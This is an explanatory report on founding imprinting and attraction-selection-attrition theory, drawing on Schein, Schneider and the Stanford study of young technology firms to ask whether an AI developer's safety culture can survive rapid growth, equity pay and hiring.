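# Founding imprinting and attraction-selection-attrition: can founders and hiring sustain a safety culture as a firm grows?

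## Two theories of how a firm gets its culture

Founding imprinting and attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) are two theories of where a firm's character comes from and why it lasts. Imprinting theorists trace it to the conditions and choices of the firm's first years. ASA theorists trace it to who applies for a job, whom the firm hires and who leaves. Sociologists and psychologists developed both theories with ordinary businesses in mind, but the theories also bear on what keeps the founders' priorities in force as a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence grows. Some of these companies began as small groups of people who feared that the technology could do great harm and wanted to develop it more carefully than their rivals. Such a company then hires thousands of others, most of whom never worked with the founders when the firm was small, and pays them partly in shares. Anthropic,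 which develops the Claude models, has grown from seven founders to about 5,300 employees.

### Culture, structure and incentives

In this report, a firm's culture is the values and norms that its members share and that guide their behaviour without orders. Structure covers ownership, authority and the rules for hiring. Incentives are the pay, promotion and equity (a stake in the firm's shares) that people receive for what they do. At a company about to release a new AI model, a rule that the safety team must approve the release is structure, and a bonus for releasing on time is an incentive. Culture influences whether an engineer reports an odd test result when no rule requires her to.

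In a safety culture, people throughout the firm treat preventing serious harm as part of their own job and accept delay or lost revenue to deal with a hazard.

The management scholar Edgar Schein defined culture more narrowly in *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture* (1983), as the pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops in coping with its problems, considers valid because they have worked well enough, and therefore teaches to newcomers. This definition excludes the philosophy a founder writes in a charter, the office layout and the dress code. An outsider therefore learns rather little about a firm's safety culture from its published safety policy. The condition that an assumption must have "worked" also makes it harder for a group to develop a safety culture. Members can see within weeks that a launch has succeeded, but they do not see the accidents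 that caution prevents, so they have fewer occasions to learn that caution works.

A value can also be strong in a firm without being widespread. Jennifer Chatman's model, which Edwards (2008) reviews in *Person–Environment Fit in Organizations*, separates a value's intensity (how strongly it ranks against other values) from its crystallisation (how widely members share it). If thirty people on a safety team believe fiercely in safety but their three thousand colleagues are indifferent, the value has intensity without crystallisation.

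Still, *Birds of a Feather* (Van den Steen and Li, 2020), a theoretical study, found that shared beliefs and preferences give rise to norms, which people may then enforce even against their own beliefs and preferences. If that is right, a new employee who thinks the founders' fears are overblown may still rebuke a colleague for skipping a safety test. The mechanism could just as well work against the founders, because if most employees value speed, an engineer who worries about safety may still hurry her colleagues.

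### Imprinting and attraction-selection-attrition

Imprinting occurs when a firm takes on features of its surroundings or founders in a short formative period and keeps them after conditions change. The idea goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, and researchers at Stanford later tested it on young technology firms. Founders decide who will own the firm, who will have authority and how to hire, with no precedent to bind them. Other people then build careers and routines around those decisions, which makes them hard to reverse, and newcomers learn them as the way the firm works. This is encouraging for a safety-minded founding team if it chooses well at the start, but bad early choices should persist for the same reasons.

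Schein's account of a manufacturer he called Founder C illustrates a lasting imprint. Founder C believed that nobody, himself included, could recognise a sound idea until an intelligent group had argued over it. He delayed decisions he favoured until the people who had to carry them out were convinced. His subordinates learned that he was much less likely to punish insubordination than to punish someone for doing what they knew to be wrong or stupid. Schein could still see these assumptions in the company ten years after its founding. But he also described a Founder B, who set up financial service firms, handed each to managers he trusted and kept his distance. The cultures of those firms varied as much as their managers did. A founder's outlook therefore passes into a firm only if the founder wants to impose it and keeps at it. Schein observed a dozen or more entrepreneurs but did not measure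 culture, and the firms he described at length had all survived, so his cases illustrate imprinting but are weak evidence of how common it is.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed ASA in the 1980s. In his cycle, the founder sets goals that attract some people and not others. The firm then selects the applicants who seem able to help it reach those goals. People who achieve their own goals there tend to stay, and people who do not fit tend to leave. As the cycle repeats, the people within a firm should grow more alike, which researchers call the homogeneity hypothesis. Oh and Han (2018) give a testable version of it, that differences in personality within a firm should gradually shrink. Schneider thought this similarity had benefits, but he expected a firm full of similar people to adapt badly when its surroundings changed.

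Schneider and his co-authors admitted that the model was vague about the ways in which a firm's people become alike, and Edwards counts this among the theory's main weaknesses. The gap matters a good deal for a safety culture, because a firm could fill up with people who share the founders' schooling, temperament and enthusiasm for the technology but not their fear of it. In a later paper, Schneider and his colleagues suggested that a firm may do best when its people agree on goals but differ in how they approach problems. A safety-minded founder would want something close to this, since a group that agrees accidents matter still needs somebody who notices hazards that everyone else misses.

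### How structure and people form a loop

The two theories are largely compatible. Founders write the first hiring rules and set the first pay, which affect who applies, who gets an offer and who stays. The people who stay pass the culture on to newcomers, a process psychologists call socialisation, and soon sit on the hiring panels themselves. All of this happened at Founder C's company, which tended to hire and keep assertive, individualistic people who suited his way of managing, and they came to feel like members of a family.

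Schneider himself ran the arrow from people to structure. An earlier psychologist, Kurt Lewin, had written behaviour as a function of the person and the environment:

B = f(P, E)

Schneider answered with an equation of his own, in which the environment is a function of the people in it and of how they behave:

E = f(P, B)

In Schneider's view, a firm has a cautious release procedure because cautious people work there, and the procedure would probably not last long after they left. Edwards pointed out that Schneider's equation alone cannot explain the ASA cycle, because applying, hiring and quitting are behaviours that people choose in response to the firm they find. He saw no reason why both equations could not hold at once. Schneider and his colleagues had already granted in 1995 that a firm and its people probably influence each other, though they still treated people as the primary influence.

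So people shape the structure, and the structure affects who joins and who stays. This loop can keep a culture steady for a long time, but it can also let the culture drift without anyone deciding to abandon the founders' aims, because each generation of staff picks the next by its own standards. If interviewers in the third year care slightly less about safety than those in the first, they will probably hire people who care slightly less still.

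Pay is part of the loop, along with the hiring rules. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, reasoned that merit pay and promotion on proven ability should attract people with a strong need for achievement, while profit-sharing and bonuses based on the whole firm's results should attract people who like to cooperate. Their experiment, in which students chose between two imaginary employers, gave the idea only weak support, because the two groups differed on just one of fourteen psychological needs, the need for achievement. Schein described a businessman, Founder A, who built a large chain of shops, kept every voting share in the family and gave no stock to his most senior lieutenants, some of whom had been with him for most of the company's life. Several of his best young managers left. Their reasons included the lack of stock options, office politics and the favours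 that A did for relatives. A was perplexed but would not change his mind.

### What it means to be paid in shares

Equity compensation is pay in shares or options, whose value depends on the firm's share price. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which is usually the share's value on the day of the grant. Vesting is the schedule by which an employee earns the right to keep a grant, commonly over four years. A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, so its staff may have to wait to sell until an employee share sale, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy their shares at a set price.

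Suppose an early engineer receives options on 10,000 shares with an exercise price of $5, vesting evenly over four years. Two years later the share price is $50. Half of her options have vested and are worth $45 each on paper, or $225,000. If she resigns, she keeps those and loses the other half, worth another $225,000. If she stays and the company arranges a share sale, she can buy 1,000 shares for $5,000 and sell them for $50,000, making $45,000 before tax. A colleague who joins then gets options on 1,000 shares with an exercise price of $50, which will bring him nothing unless the share price rises.

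If the company then postpones a product because of a safety problem, before anyone has sold shares, and the share price falls to $40, the engineer's grant loses $100,000 of its paper value, while the newcomer loses only a hoped-for gain. Early employees are the most likely to carry the founding culture, and in a firm whose shares have risen, they often also have the most money at stake in the next decision.

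Vesting also complicates attrition, the last step of ASA. Schneider's cycle requires people who do not fit to leave, but an engineer with $225,000 of unvested options has a reason to stay two more years even after she stops believing in the firm. A share sale after vesting may then make it easier for many people to leave at once, including the founders' oldest allies.

### Two meanings of dilution, and two ways that behaviour changes

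Headcount dilution is the fall in early employees' share of the workforce as a firm hires. If 50 early employees all stay while the firm grows to 1,000, they go from the whole workforce to 5% of it. Share dilution happens when a company issues new shares, which makes each existing share a smaller fraction of the total. Either kind of dilution can happen without the other. Founder A's family held all the voting stock of a retail chain, though relatives can have been only a small part of its staff. Other founders might sell control to investors while the firm still has only a few employees. Losing votes changes the firm's structure, because it changes who can overrule whom. Headcount dilution puts the culture at risk even when the founders have complete control.

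Similar care is needed when a firm's behaviour changes after it changes its pay. If ten safety reviewers together raise 40 objections a year, and the company then ties bonuses to release dates, the next year's total might be 25. The same ten people may now raise two or three objections each instead of four. That is an incentive effect, in which the same people behave differently because their rewards have changed. Or five reviewers may have left in disgust and been replaced by more relaxed people who raise one objection each, while the five who stayed still raise four each. That is a sorting effect, in which the firm behaves differently because different people work there. The total is the same in both cases, so an observer has to follow individuals over time to tell which effect occurred. Scrapping the bonus might undo an incentive effect fairly soon, but it would not bring back the five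 who left.

### Where the theories part: growth and high pay

Researchers who think a firm's founding has lasting effects expect the first choices about ownership, authority and employment to go on shaping behaviour after most of the founders' early colleagues have left. Those who think a firm's culture comes from its people expect it to last as long as the firm attracts, picks and keeps the same sort of person. A third view is that incentives outweigh both, and that most careful people, even under careful founders, will speed up if the reward for speed is large enough.

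The theories differ on whether and how growth threatens a culture. If the founding has a lasting effect, newcomers enter a settled structure and learn its ways, so their number is not in itself a threat. If the culture comes from the people in the firm, it depends on whether hiring standards survive the pace of growth, because a firm that has to fill a thousand posts in a year may take applicants it would once have turned away. On the incentive view, the concern is what comes with growth, such as outside investors and revenue targets. Schein thought that growth strains founding assumptions, above all when a firm brings in professional managers who care more about short-run financial results. Owners can insist on practices that do not pay in the short run, but hired managers mostly cannot, and they often want to change those practices first. He saw hope in promoting "hybrids", insiders who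 hold to the core of the old assumptions and have learned some new ones.

The views also differ on how high pay affects a safety culture. On the incentive view, it biases the judgement of people who already work at the firm, including founders, because caution now costs them money. On the ASA view, large pay packages may attract people who would work anywhere that paid as much, and the firm must then rely on its interviewers to tell them from applicants who believe in its mission. A defender of imprinting can reply that pay policy is one more early choice, and that a firm with a strong sense of purpose can pay well and keep its culture. Wealth may even help, since an employee who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to object or resign.

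## The case that founding conditions last

Arthur Stinchcombe made the original argument about whole industries. In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), he compared the workforces of American industries in the mid-twentieth century with the periods in which those industries had formed. Farming, building and retailing, which are older than the factory, still relied heavily on self-employed people and unpaid relatives. Younger industries had more clerks, and the youngest had more professionals in positions of authority. An industry seemed to keep the way of organising work that was current when it began.

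Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an old organisational form might survive. It may still be the most efficient form for its purpose. Traditions, vested interests and a supporting ideology may protect it. Or the organisation may face so little competition that it can survive without being better than its rivals. A company that develops advanced AI cannot rely on weak competition, because its rivals may win customers while it waits for the results of a safety test.

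### What counts as an imprint

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, in *Imprinting* (2013), define imprinting by three conditions. The organisation goes through a short sensitive period in which it is unusually open to influence, it takes on features in that period that reflect its surroundings, and those features last even though the surroundings change a good deal.

Suppose engineers start a company the year after a fatal accident in their industry and give every employee the power to stop a launch. If employees still have that power twenty years later, when few people remember the accident and rival firms launch twice as fast, the company carries an imprint. But if a regulator has since required every firm in the industry to have the same rule, the rule's survival isn't evidence of imprinting, because the regulation is enough to explain it.

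Path dependence is a similar idea, but it can begin at any point in a firm's life. An event, often small or accidental, sets off a chain of steps in which each makes the next more likely. A firm might buy a testing tool in its fifteenth year, train its staff on it and write its other software to work with it. The firm would then find it hard to switch tools, for reasons unrelated to its founding.

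A cohort effect is a difference between groups of firms that began at different times, whatever the cause. Firms founded during a boom may be alike because they all picked up habits common at the time, which would be imprinting, or merely because they are the same age. A single firm can also carry an imprint from an unusual founder that no other firm of its generation shares.

### Why early choices are hard to undo

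The simplest reason founding conditions last is that early choices still work, so nobody revisits them. People also come to have a stake in those choices. For example, if a founder lets a safety team veto releases, the people who use the veto gain jobs and status from it, and they will probably defend it against a later manager who wants to remove it.

Practices also depend on one another. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) gives the example of a start-up that plans to spend heavily on training. It gains more than other firms from screening applicants carefully and discouraging people from quitting, and doing both makes its training more valuable. A manager who drops the screening to save time therefore wastes some of the money spent on training. The paper also suggests a psychological reason. Employees learn what a firm expects faster when its practices are consistent, and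 managers find it a strain to believe both that their staff are trustworthy and that they need close watching.

Founding conditions may also last because employees think they have struck a bargain with the firm. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, pointed out that new terms of employment can make people's skills obsolete, shift power between them and break an understanding on which they took the job. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, treated these terms as part of a firm's identity, meaning the features that insiders and outsiders take for granted. In their view, members can still see a firm as the same one after it changes its products or senior leaders, but hardly after it changes the basis on which they belong to it.

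Finally, a firm with a well-known way of working attracts applicants who like it, which is the first step of the attraction-selection-attrition cycle.

### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

The best test of these ideas began in 1994, when Stanford researchers started studying young technology firms in Silicon Valley. The firms had to have at least ten employees and be no more than about ten years old. Most worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors or medical technology. The researchers approached 250 of the 676 firms that qualified, and Baron and colleagues based their 1996 paper on the first 100 that agreed. Later rounds brought the total to 186, of which 177 were independent companies. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

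Trained students interviewed a founder for about an hour, the current chief executive for 45 minutes and the manager responsible for personnel for an hour and a half. They asked the founder whether he or she had started the company with an organisational model or blueprint in mind, and asked the chief executive whether he or she had one now. Roughly two-thirds of the founders in the first hundred firms could describe some sort of blueprint. Others rejected the idea, and one called models a source of failure for start-ups.

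From the transcripts, the researchers worked out what they called an employment blueprint, the founders' idea of how people should be attached to the firm, selected and coordinated. Some founders hoped people would stay because they loved a company that felt like a family, while others relied on interesting work, and a few on money alone. When hiring, founders looked for skills they needed immediately, long-term potential, or fit with the firm's values and people. To coordinate the work, they relied on peer pressure, professional training, formal procedures or their own direct oversight.

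These options allow 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, but the answers clustered in a few, and the researchers named five. The counts below come from the 156 firms for which Hannan and colleagues had answers from both a founder and a chief executive.

| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Coordination | Founders who held it | Firms where the chief executive still held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
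| Star | Work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of the five | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 70 | 48 |

Founders who plan to hire for shared values, and to rely on colleagues to hold one another to them, have in mind something close to the commitment blueprint. That blueprint was rare among the founders studied, and nearly half of them fitted no type. The engineering blueprint was the most common, partly because the researchers chose the engineering answer by default when a founder would not rank one answer above another.

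### What founders' blueprints predicted

For 69 of the first hundred firms, Baron and colleagues traced when each adopted any of 25 personnel practices, from organisation charts to profit-sharing. At that stage they sorted founders' blueprints into four types, including a "factory" type that they later split into bureaucracy and autocracy. After they allowed for industry, age and number of employees, the founder's blueprint still made a detectable difference to 18 of the 25 practices. Firms with commitment founders introduced background checks on applicants at about six times the rate of factory firms. Firms with star founders introduced stock options at about three times the factory rate, presumably because these firms had the most to lose if a key scientist left.

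Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The count of 18 includes differences that were significant only at the 10% level, and with three comparisons for each practice, luck could have produced six or seven of them. Every comparison was with the factory type, whose founders tended to regard personnel policy as a distraction, so much of the result is that founders who cared little for such policies ended up with fewer of them. Both a firm's early ideas and its growth affected its personnel system. The number of employees also mattered for 18 practices, though not the same 18.

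An earlier paper by the same group, which Baron and colleagues summarised in 2001, provides better evidence of an imprint. The researchers had an independent measure of how many managers and administrators each firm employed at the time of the study. The founder's original blueprint predicted this number, even though the founder might have left years before, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not.

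The blueprints themselves, however, did not last especially well. Hannan and colleagues found that 49% of firms had changed on at least one of the three dimensions by the time of the interviews, when most were still under ten years old. Bureaucracy gained the most. Only 8 founders started with it, but 26 chief executives had adopted or kept it, 12 of them at firms founded on the engineering blueprint. If an imprint must persist despite later change, about half of these firms had lost part of theirs within a few years. The finding on managers suggests that the personnel practices a blueprint produced may have lasted longer than the blueprint.

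### When firms changed their blueprint

The Stanford group's most striking results concern how much changing a founding culture harms a firm, rather than how often firms make such changes. The harm could be large even if the changes are common.

Baron and colleagues began with turnover, the share of employees who leave each year. They had usable figures for 101 firms, with an average of about 13% a year. Because a few firms had very high turnover, they worked with its square root, and their simplest model was this:

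√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed)

A firm that changed nothing has a predicted turnover of 2.594², or about 7%. A firm that changed on all three dimensions has a predicted turnover of (2.594 + 1.980)², or about 21%. The gap is about 14 percentage points. The paper reports it as 3.92 because it squares the difference between the two square roots. The effect stayed strong after the researchers controlled for the firm's age, size, industry, funding and changes of chief executive.

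Turnover on this scale soon removes a founding generation. By the paper's calculation, a firm that loses 13% of its people each year keeps 57% of its original group after four years, and one that loses 26% keeps just under 30%.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the people who left were long-serving staff or recent recruits who found that they had joined the wrong firm. They had no record of individual departures, so they looked at how long the remaining staff had been there. For each dimension that had changed, the share of employees with five or more years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5.1 points higher. This suggests that long-serving staff left, although Baron and colleagues admitted that they could not draw strong conclusions from such data. If this is right, it would matter a great deal to a safety culture,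 because the people who best remember the founding priorities would be the first to leave when those priorities changed. Firms with commitment founders, by contrast, had many more long-serving staff than otherwise similar firms with bureaucratic founders.

Among the 54 firms with complete figures, those with higher turnover also had slower revenue growth. Changing the blueprint had no significant effect on revenue after controlling for turnover. So the damage seems to have come from losing people, and a firm that changed its blueprint but kept its staff might have avoided it.

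Hannan and colleagues then followed the firms to June 2001 to see which failed, which listed on the stock market and how the listed ones fared. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the risk of failure. Hiring an outsider as chief executive while keeping the blueprint made no detectable difference to that risk, although most people would expect it to be the greater shock. Neither change affected a firm's chance of listing.

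The tripling is estimated from only 28 failures among 154 firms, so the true figure could be anywhere from slightly above one to about nine times. No firm with a commitment founder failed, which is encouraging for founders who hire on values, but there were only 11 such firms. If each had faced the average failure risk of about 18%, all 11 would still have survived by luck about one time in nine.

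Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those that had changed their blueprint without hiring an outsider grew in market value about 5% a month more slowly than those that had done neither. The paper compounds this into a 5.8-fold gap over three years. That calculation assumes that a firm's value carries over fully from one month to the next, but the paper estimates that 98% of it does, on a logarithmic scale. With that figure, the gap after three years is between three and four times, which is still very large.

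### Founders who leave and founders who change their minds

These results are fairly reassuring about founder succession. In the turnover study, replacing the chief executive appeared to make more employees leave, but the effect weakened once Baron and colleagues controlled for changes to the blueprint. Employees seem to have tolerated a new boss as long as the terms on which they had joined stayed the same.

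The two changes tended to come together. Of the 60 firms in the 2006 study that had hired an outsider as chief executive, 42 (70%) had also changed their blueprint, compared with 33 (34%) of the other 96 firms. A board that replaces a safety-minded founder can in principle keep the founder's way of running the firm, but most boards in this sample brought in somebody who ran it differently. The group's earlier work had also found that commitment and star firms were more likely than others to bring in a chief executive who was not a founder, and did so sooner, so the firms that leaned most on a founder's personal ties were among the quickest to put somebody else in charge.

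Changing the blueprint seems to have done more harm when the original leader did it. In the turnover study, the link between a changed blueprint and departures was stronger in firms still under their first chief executive, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Similarly, among the listed firms, a changed blueprint reduced growth by about 5% a month under existing leadership and about 3% when an outsider had also arrived. Hannan and colleagues suggested that employees feel more betrayed when the person who made them a promise breaks it. If so, founders who loosen their own safety commitments may lose more of their early staff than hired successors who do the same.

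### The strain of growth

The firms in the study that grew had to coordinate many more people, which tends to favour formal procedures. Michael Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who wrote about the project for Stanford's business school, that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, but that moving to them from a star or commitment blueprint "proves to be dangerous".

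The papers give this warning little support. No firm with a commitment founder became a bureaucracy, so nobody could observe how that change would turn out. Only one star firm made that change, and its turnover was very high. Hannan's remark may well be right as a judgement from years of interviews, but it goes beyond the figures.

It also leaves a safety-minded founder with a hard choice, because a large AI developer needs formal procedures for testing and release however well its people know one another. One option is to introduce the procedures early. Baron and colleagues found that firms which began as bureaucracies and stayed that way had low turnover, which surprised them because engineers in Silicon Valley were known to dislike bureaucracy. They guessed that these founders had planned for a larger company from the start and hired people who would be comfortable in one. One founder,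 who had worked for two big technology companies, wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive and planned to hire a personnel specialist when the firm reached 50 people. There were only a handful of such firms, but people who join a company with strict release rules have less reason to feel cheated by them than people who joined before the rules existed.

The make-up of the founding team may also limit how a firm can grow. In *Founding the Future* (2008), Christine Beckman and Diane Burton followed the top management of young Silicon Valley firms from founding towards a stock-market listing. Teams whose founders had narrow experience had trouble adding executives with expertise the team lacked, while broadly experienced teams were more successful at reaching a listing. A company founded only by researchers may similarly struggle to hire, and listen to, people who know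 how to run a safety department. This extrapolates from Beckman and Burton's study, which covered functions such as engineering, sales and finance.

### Where founders get their ideas, and later imprints

Founders rarely invent a blueprint from nothing. Many of those in the Stanford interviews had borrowed from a former employer. One wanted his company to feel like a family because he remembered working at Hewlett-Packard, where co-founder Bill Hewlett still cooked hamburgers at the company picnic. Baron and colleagues noted that some founders also named a company they did not want theirs to resemble. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and may have kept some of its habits and rejected others.

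Damon Phillips found stronger evidence of inheritance among Silicon Valley law firms. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (2005), he traced the founders of new firms to their previous employers. Founders from firms where women had held leading positions were more likely to promote women in their own. People evidently carry over assumptions about who belongs in charge, perhaps without meaning to. A founder who leaves a company over its attitude to safety could still reproduce much of its hiring, pace of work and treatment of dissent, because that is how she learned to run a laboratory.

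Founding may not be the only sensitive period. Marquis and Tilcsik argued that later upheavals can open an organisation to new influences, which form a second imprint on top of the first. Outside investment is one likely source of such influence. In the turnover study, more people left the longer a firm had been backed by venture capital, and the researchers suspected that investors were helping to make firms more formal and to replace early employees. A stock-market listing may be another time when a new imprint forms. One chief executive told the interviewers that his staff, all shareholders, had worked towards the listing for six years. He worried about what would motivate them once they could sell their shares, and was looking for a new goal. The people who choose a company's new goal at such a time may have more influence than at any point since the founding.

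### Weak points in the evidence

Most studies of company culture look only at old firms that have survived. The Stanford researchers chose young firms to avoid this bias, but they could not remove it entirely because a firm had to reach about ten employees to enter the sample. They therefore missed any start-up that failed in its first year because of its blueprint. Still, the sample does not seem to have been unusually stable, since 21 of the first hundred firms had closed, moved away, merged or been bought by May 1996.

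Founders' memories are a greater worry, because a founder may describe the original plan to fit what the firm later became. But in 82% of the first hundred firms, someone other than the founder supplied the dates of the personnel practices. Some founders also admitted that their first ideas had been naive. The finding about managers is further evidence against this bias. If people had been tailoring their accounts to fit the present, the current chief executive's account should have matched the present firm better than the founder's did.

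The overlap between blueprint and other characteristics of a firm is a more serious problem. Founders with similar blueprints often had similar businesses. Of the 15 medical firms in the first hundred, 80% had founders with a star blueprint, compared with 17% of the rest. Strategy is even harder to separate from blueprint. At first, the founder's blueprint seemed to have a very large effect on how soon a firm hired a full-time personnel manager. Firms with every other blueprint did so at about eight times the rate of factory-blueprint firms or more. When Baron and colleagues added the founder's business strategy to the model, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Companies that meant to compete on technology hired personnel managers early, and they also tended to have certain blueprints. In the 2006 study, by contrast, strategy had no systematic relation to failure,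 listing or market value, so it probably does not explain those results.

Trouble at a firm might also cause both a change of blueprint and its later failure. Hannan told Rigoglioso that firms often change how they manage employees to cut costs, and some founders and chief executives described pressure from investors when money was short. The 2006 paper reduces this problem by measuring the change of blueprint before the outcome and controlling for revenue and venture funding. In the turnover study, the effect also remained after controlling for layoffs, large losses and lawsuits. But that study tested the effect on departures, not on firm failure, and a firm in less visible financial decline could still have changed its blueprint and then failed for unrelated reasons.

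All these firms were also in one region in the 1990s, when an unhappy engineer there could find another job within days. Unhappy employees elsewhere might stay. The labour market for leading AI researchers is similar, so the finding about departures may apply to AI companies better than to most others.

The largest gap is that a blueprint describes how a firm binds people to it, selects them and coordinates their work, but not what it wants them to achieve. Two companies could both hire for fit and rely on peers to uphold standards, yet employees at one might be ashamed to release an untested system while those at the other are ashamed to release it after a competitor. The Stanford researchers would have classified both under the commitment blueprint. Their results make it plausible that hiring on values and peer pressure can last as a firm grows, but the researchers never measured whether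 the values stayed the same.

Values of this kind may well be more fragile. An orientation programme or a newsletter costs little, and few rivals gain anything if a firm keeps it for ten years. A company that delays a major release can lose a large sum and its place in the market. Weak competition, one of Stinchcombe's reasons why founding features survive, therefore protects a newsletter much better than it protects caution about releases.

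An imprint may also stay in place while its function changes, as Lien De Cuyper, Bart Clarysse and Nelson Phillips argued in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (2020). Marquis and Zhi Huang had described something similar among American banks in *Acquisitions as Exaptation* (2010). Banks founded in states that allowed branches had learned to run scattered offices, and they later used the same skill to absorb other banks. Not every such change would be useful. A safety review that founders set up to stop dangerous releases could continue for years under the same name, with the same weekly meeting, while its main function became to reassure customers and regulators. Checking whether the original imprint is still there would require finding out how many releases the review has delayed.

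## The case that hiring and exit make the culture

Founding rules are not enough to preserve a culture if a safety review can keep its name and weekly meeting after its purpose has changed. Benjamin Schneider, who proposed the attraction-selection-attrition cycle, argued in a 1987 article, "The People Make the Place", that the kind of people in a firm mattered more. He updated the argument with colleagues in 1995. Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991) recount in *Some Differences Make a Difference* that he offered the theory to counter work psychologists' habit of explaining behaviour by a firm's structure, technology and surroundings. Those who put incentives first still defend that habit.

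### Schneider's argument, step by step

Schneider's account starts with the founder's goals, which he took to express the founder's personality. A founder who dreads accidents, for example, sets up a long testing procedure and looks for colleagues who will run the tests willingly. Her goals and early procedures then give outsiders an idea of what working there would be like.

The next steps rest on a well-established psychological finding that people tend to like those who resemble them. Applicants prefer firms whose staff seem similar to them, and interviewers prefer applicants who seem similar to them. If a newcomer and her colleagues find, as they get to know one another, that they are less alike than they thought, they feel less comfortable together, and she may resign or her colleagues may push her out.

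The firm's structure then follows from its people. Schneider therefore expected a manager who changes the structure but keeps the same kind of people to fail. For example, a new chief executive might try to make a careless firm careful by giving a safety team the power to stop releases. If the engineers still think testing is a waste of time, they will look for ways round the safety team, and the old habits will probably return.

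Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, gave the example of the merger of Chrysler and Mercedes, which he thought failed because the two companies had different priorities in designing, making and selling cars, and therefore different kinds of people. However, he was explaining the failure after it happened, and mergers fail for many reasons.

The Stanford study of young technology firms supports the argument only in part. When those firms changed their employment terms, more of their staff left. Changing a firm's structure can therefore change its people too, because those who dislike the new rules resign and people who like them apply. Schneider was probably right that rules need people who support them, but a determined manager may be able to get such people by changing the rules and waiting for staff to turn over.

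### How to test whether people grow more alike

The homogeneity hypothesis is about change over time, but most researchers have tested the weaker claim that people in the same firm are more alike than people in different firms. They measure a trait in the staff of several firms, then split the variation into differences between firms and differences within them.

Imagine two firms of three people each, whose caution a researcher has scored from 1 to 10. The people at Firm A score 4, 6 and 8, and those at Firm B score 2, 4 and 6. The firms' averages are 6 and 4, and the average of all six people is 5. To find the variation between firms, the researcher gives everyone their own firm's average and adds up the squared distances from 5, which makes 6 × 1² = 6. To find the variation within firms, she adds up the squared distances of the real scores from each firm's average. That makes 4 + 0 + 4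 = 8 in each firm, or 16 in all. The share of variation that lies between firms, which statisticians call eta squared, is then:

η² = between ÷ (between + within) = 6 ÷ (6 + 16) ≈ 0.27

A value of 0 would mean that the firms had the same average, and a value of 1 would mean that everyone within each firm had the same score.

A result of 0.27 does not show that a firm's employees have become more alike. Firm A may have employed the same three people since its first day. It may also make medical devices while Firm B makes video games, in which case the gap may come mostly from the type of work rather than from anything particular to either firm. To show growing similarity, the researcher would have to return some years later and find that Firm A's scores had narrowed, say to 5, 6 and 7. Oh and Han took the theory to imply this gradual narrowing.

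Even then, she would have to follow individuals to know whether sorting had caused it. People who score 5 and 7 may have replaced those who scored 4 and 8, or the original three may have stayed and picked up one another's views.

The hypothesis also concerns only the spread of the scores, but a founder cares at least as much about their level. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 are as close together as scores of 5, 6 and 7, so a firm could grow more uniform, as Schneider predicted, while losing nearly all of its founder's caution.

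### How much firms differ

Schneider and three colleagues published the largest test in 1998. *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) reports that they studied 12,739 managers from 142 organisations, using the archives of the Center for Creative Leadership, which runs courses for managers. The managers, mostly middle-aged white men, had taken the Myers-Briggs test, a questionnaire that sorts people into personality types. Their personality profiles differed by both organisation and industry.

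This is good evidence that firms differ, but not that they differ much. In a sample of this size, a difference between firms that accounts for less than 2% of the variation in a trait would be statistically significant. The researchers also compared firms at only one date, so they could show that similar people cluster in the same firms, but not that people within a firm become more alike over time.

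Jackson and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the effect. They followed 939 executives on the top management teams of 93 American bank holding companies from 1985 to 1988. They used business directories to find each executive's age, length of service, level of education, military service and experience outside finance, and whether they had a business degree. An executive's company accounted for about 24% of the variation in these traits.

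Some of that is chance, because ten people drawn at random will rarely have exactly the average age of the whole industry. Assigning the 939 executives to the 93 teams at random would still have produced a figure of about 92 ÷ 938, or 10%. That leaves about 14 percentage points to explain. Socialisation cannot explain much of it, since imitating colleagues doesn't change a person's age or military record. But as Billsberry points out, these are facts about people's backgrounds, while Schneider's theory concerns their personalities, attitudes and values.

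### Who applies

The first step of the cycle, attraction, has less support. In the experiment by Bretz and colleagues, 211 students watched a recorded job interview of about five minutes for each of two imaginary employers, then accepted an offer from one of them. Students who chose the employer that rewarded individual performance averaged 56.1 on need for achievement, against 53.9 for the others, a gap that accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in scores. A formula that used all fourteen psychological needs correctly predicted the choices of 60% of the students, but always guessing the more popular employer would have been right 55% of the time.

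The researchers' 1989 version used broader personality factors. In *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, Bretz and Dreher (1990) reported that students who preferred individual rewards scored 58 on orientation towards work, against 54 for the rest. The two groups' scores were equally spread out, and Bretz and Dreher described the support for the hypothesis as limited.

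Real job seekers may behave differently from students in a laboratory. A 1996 study by Daniel Cable and Timothy Judge, reviewed by Billsberry, found that students looking for work were somewhat more inclined to take a job if they thought the company shared their values (a correlation of 0.24 among 273 people). But in a follow-up a year later, neither a student's own sense of fit nor a measured match of values was associated with accepting an offer.

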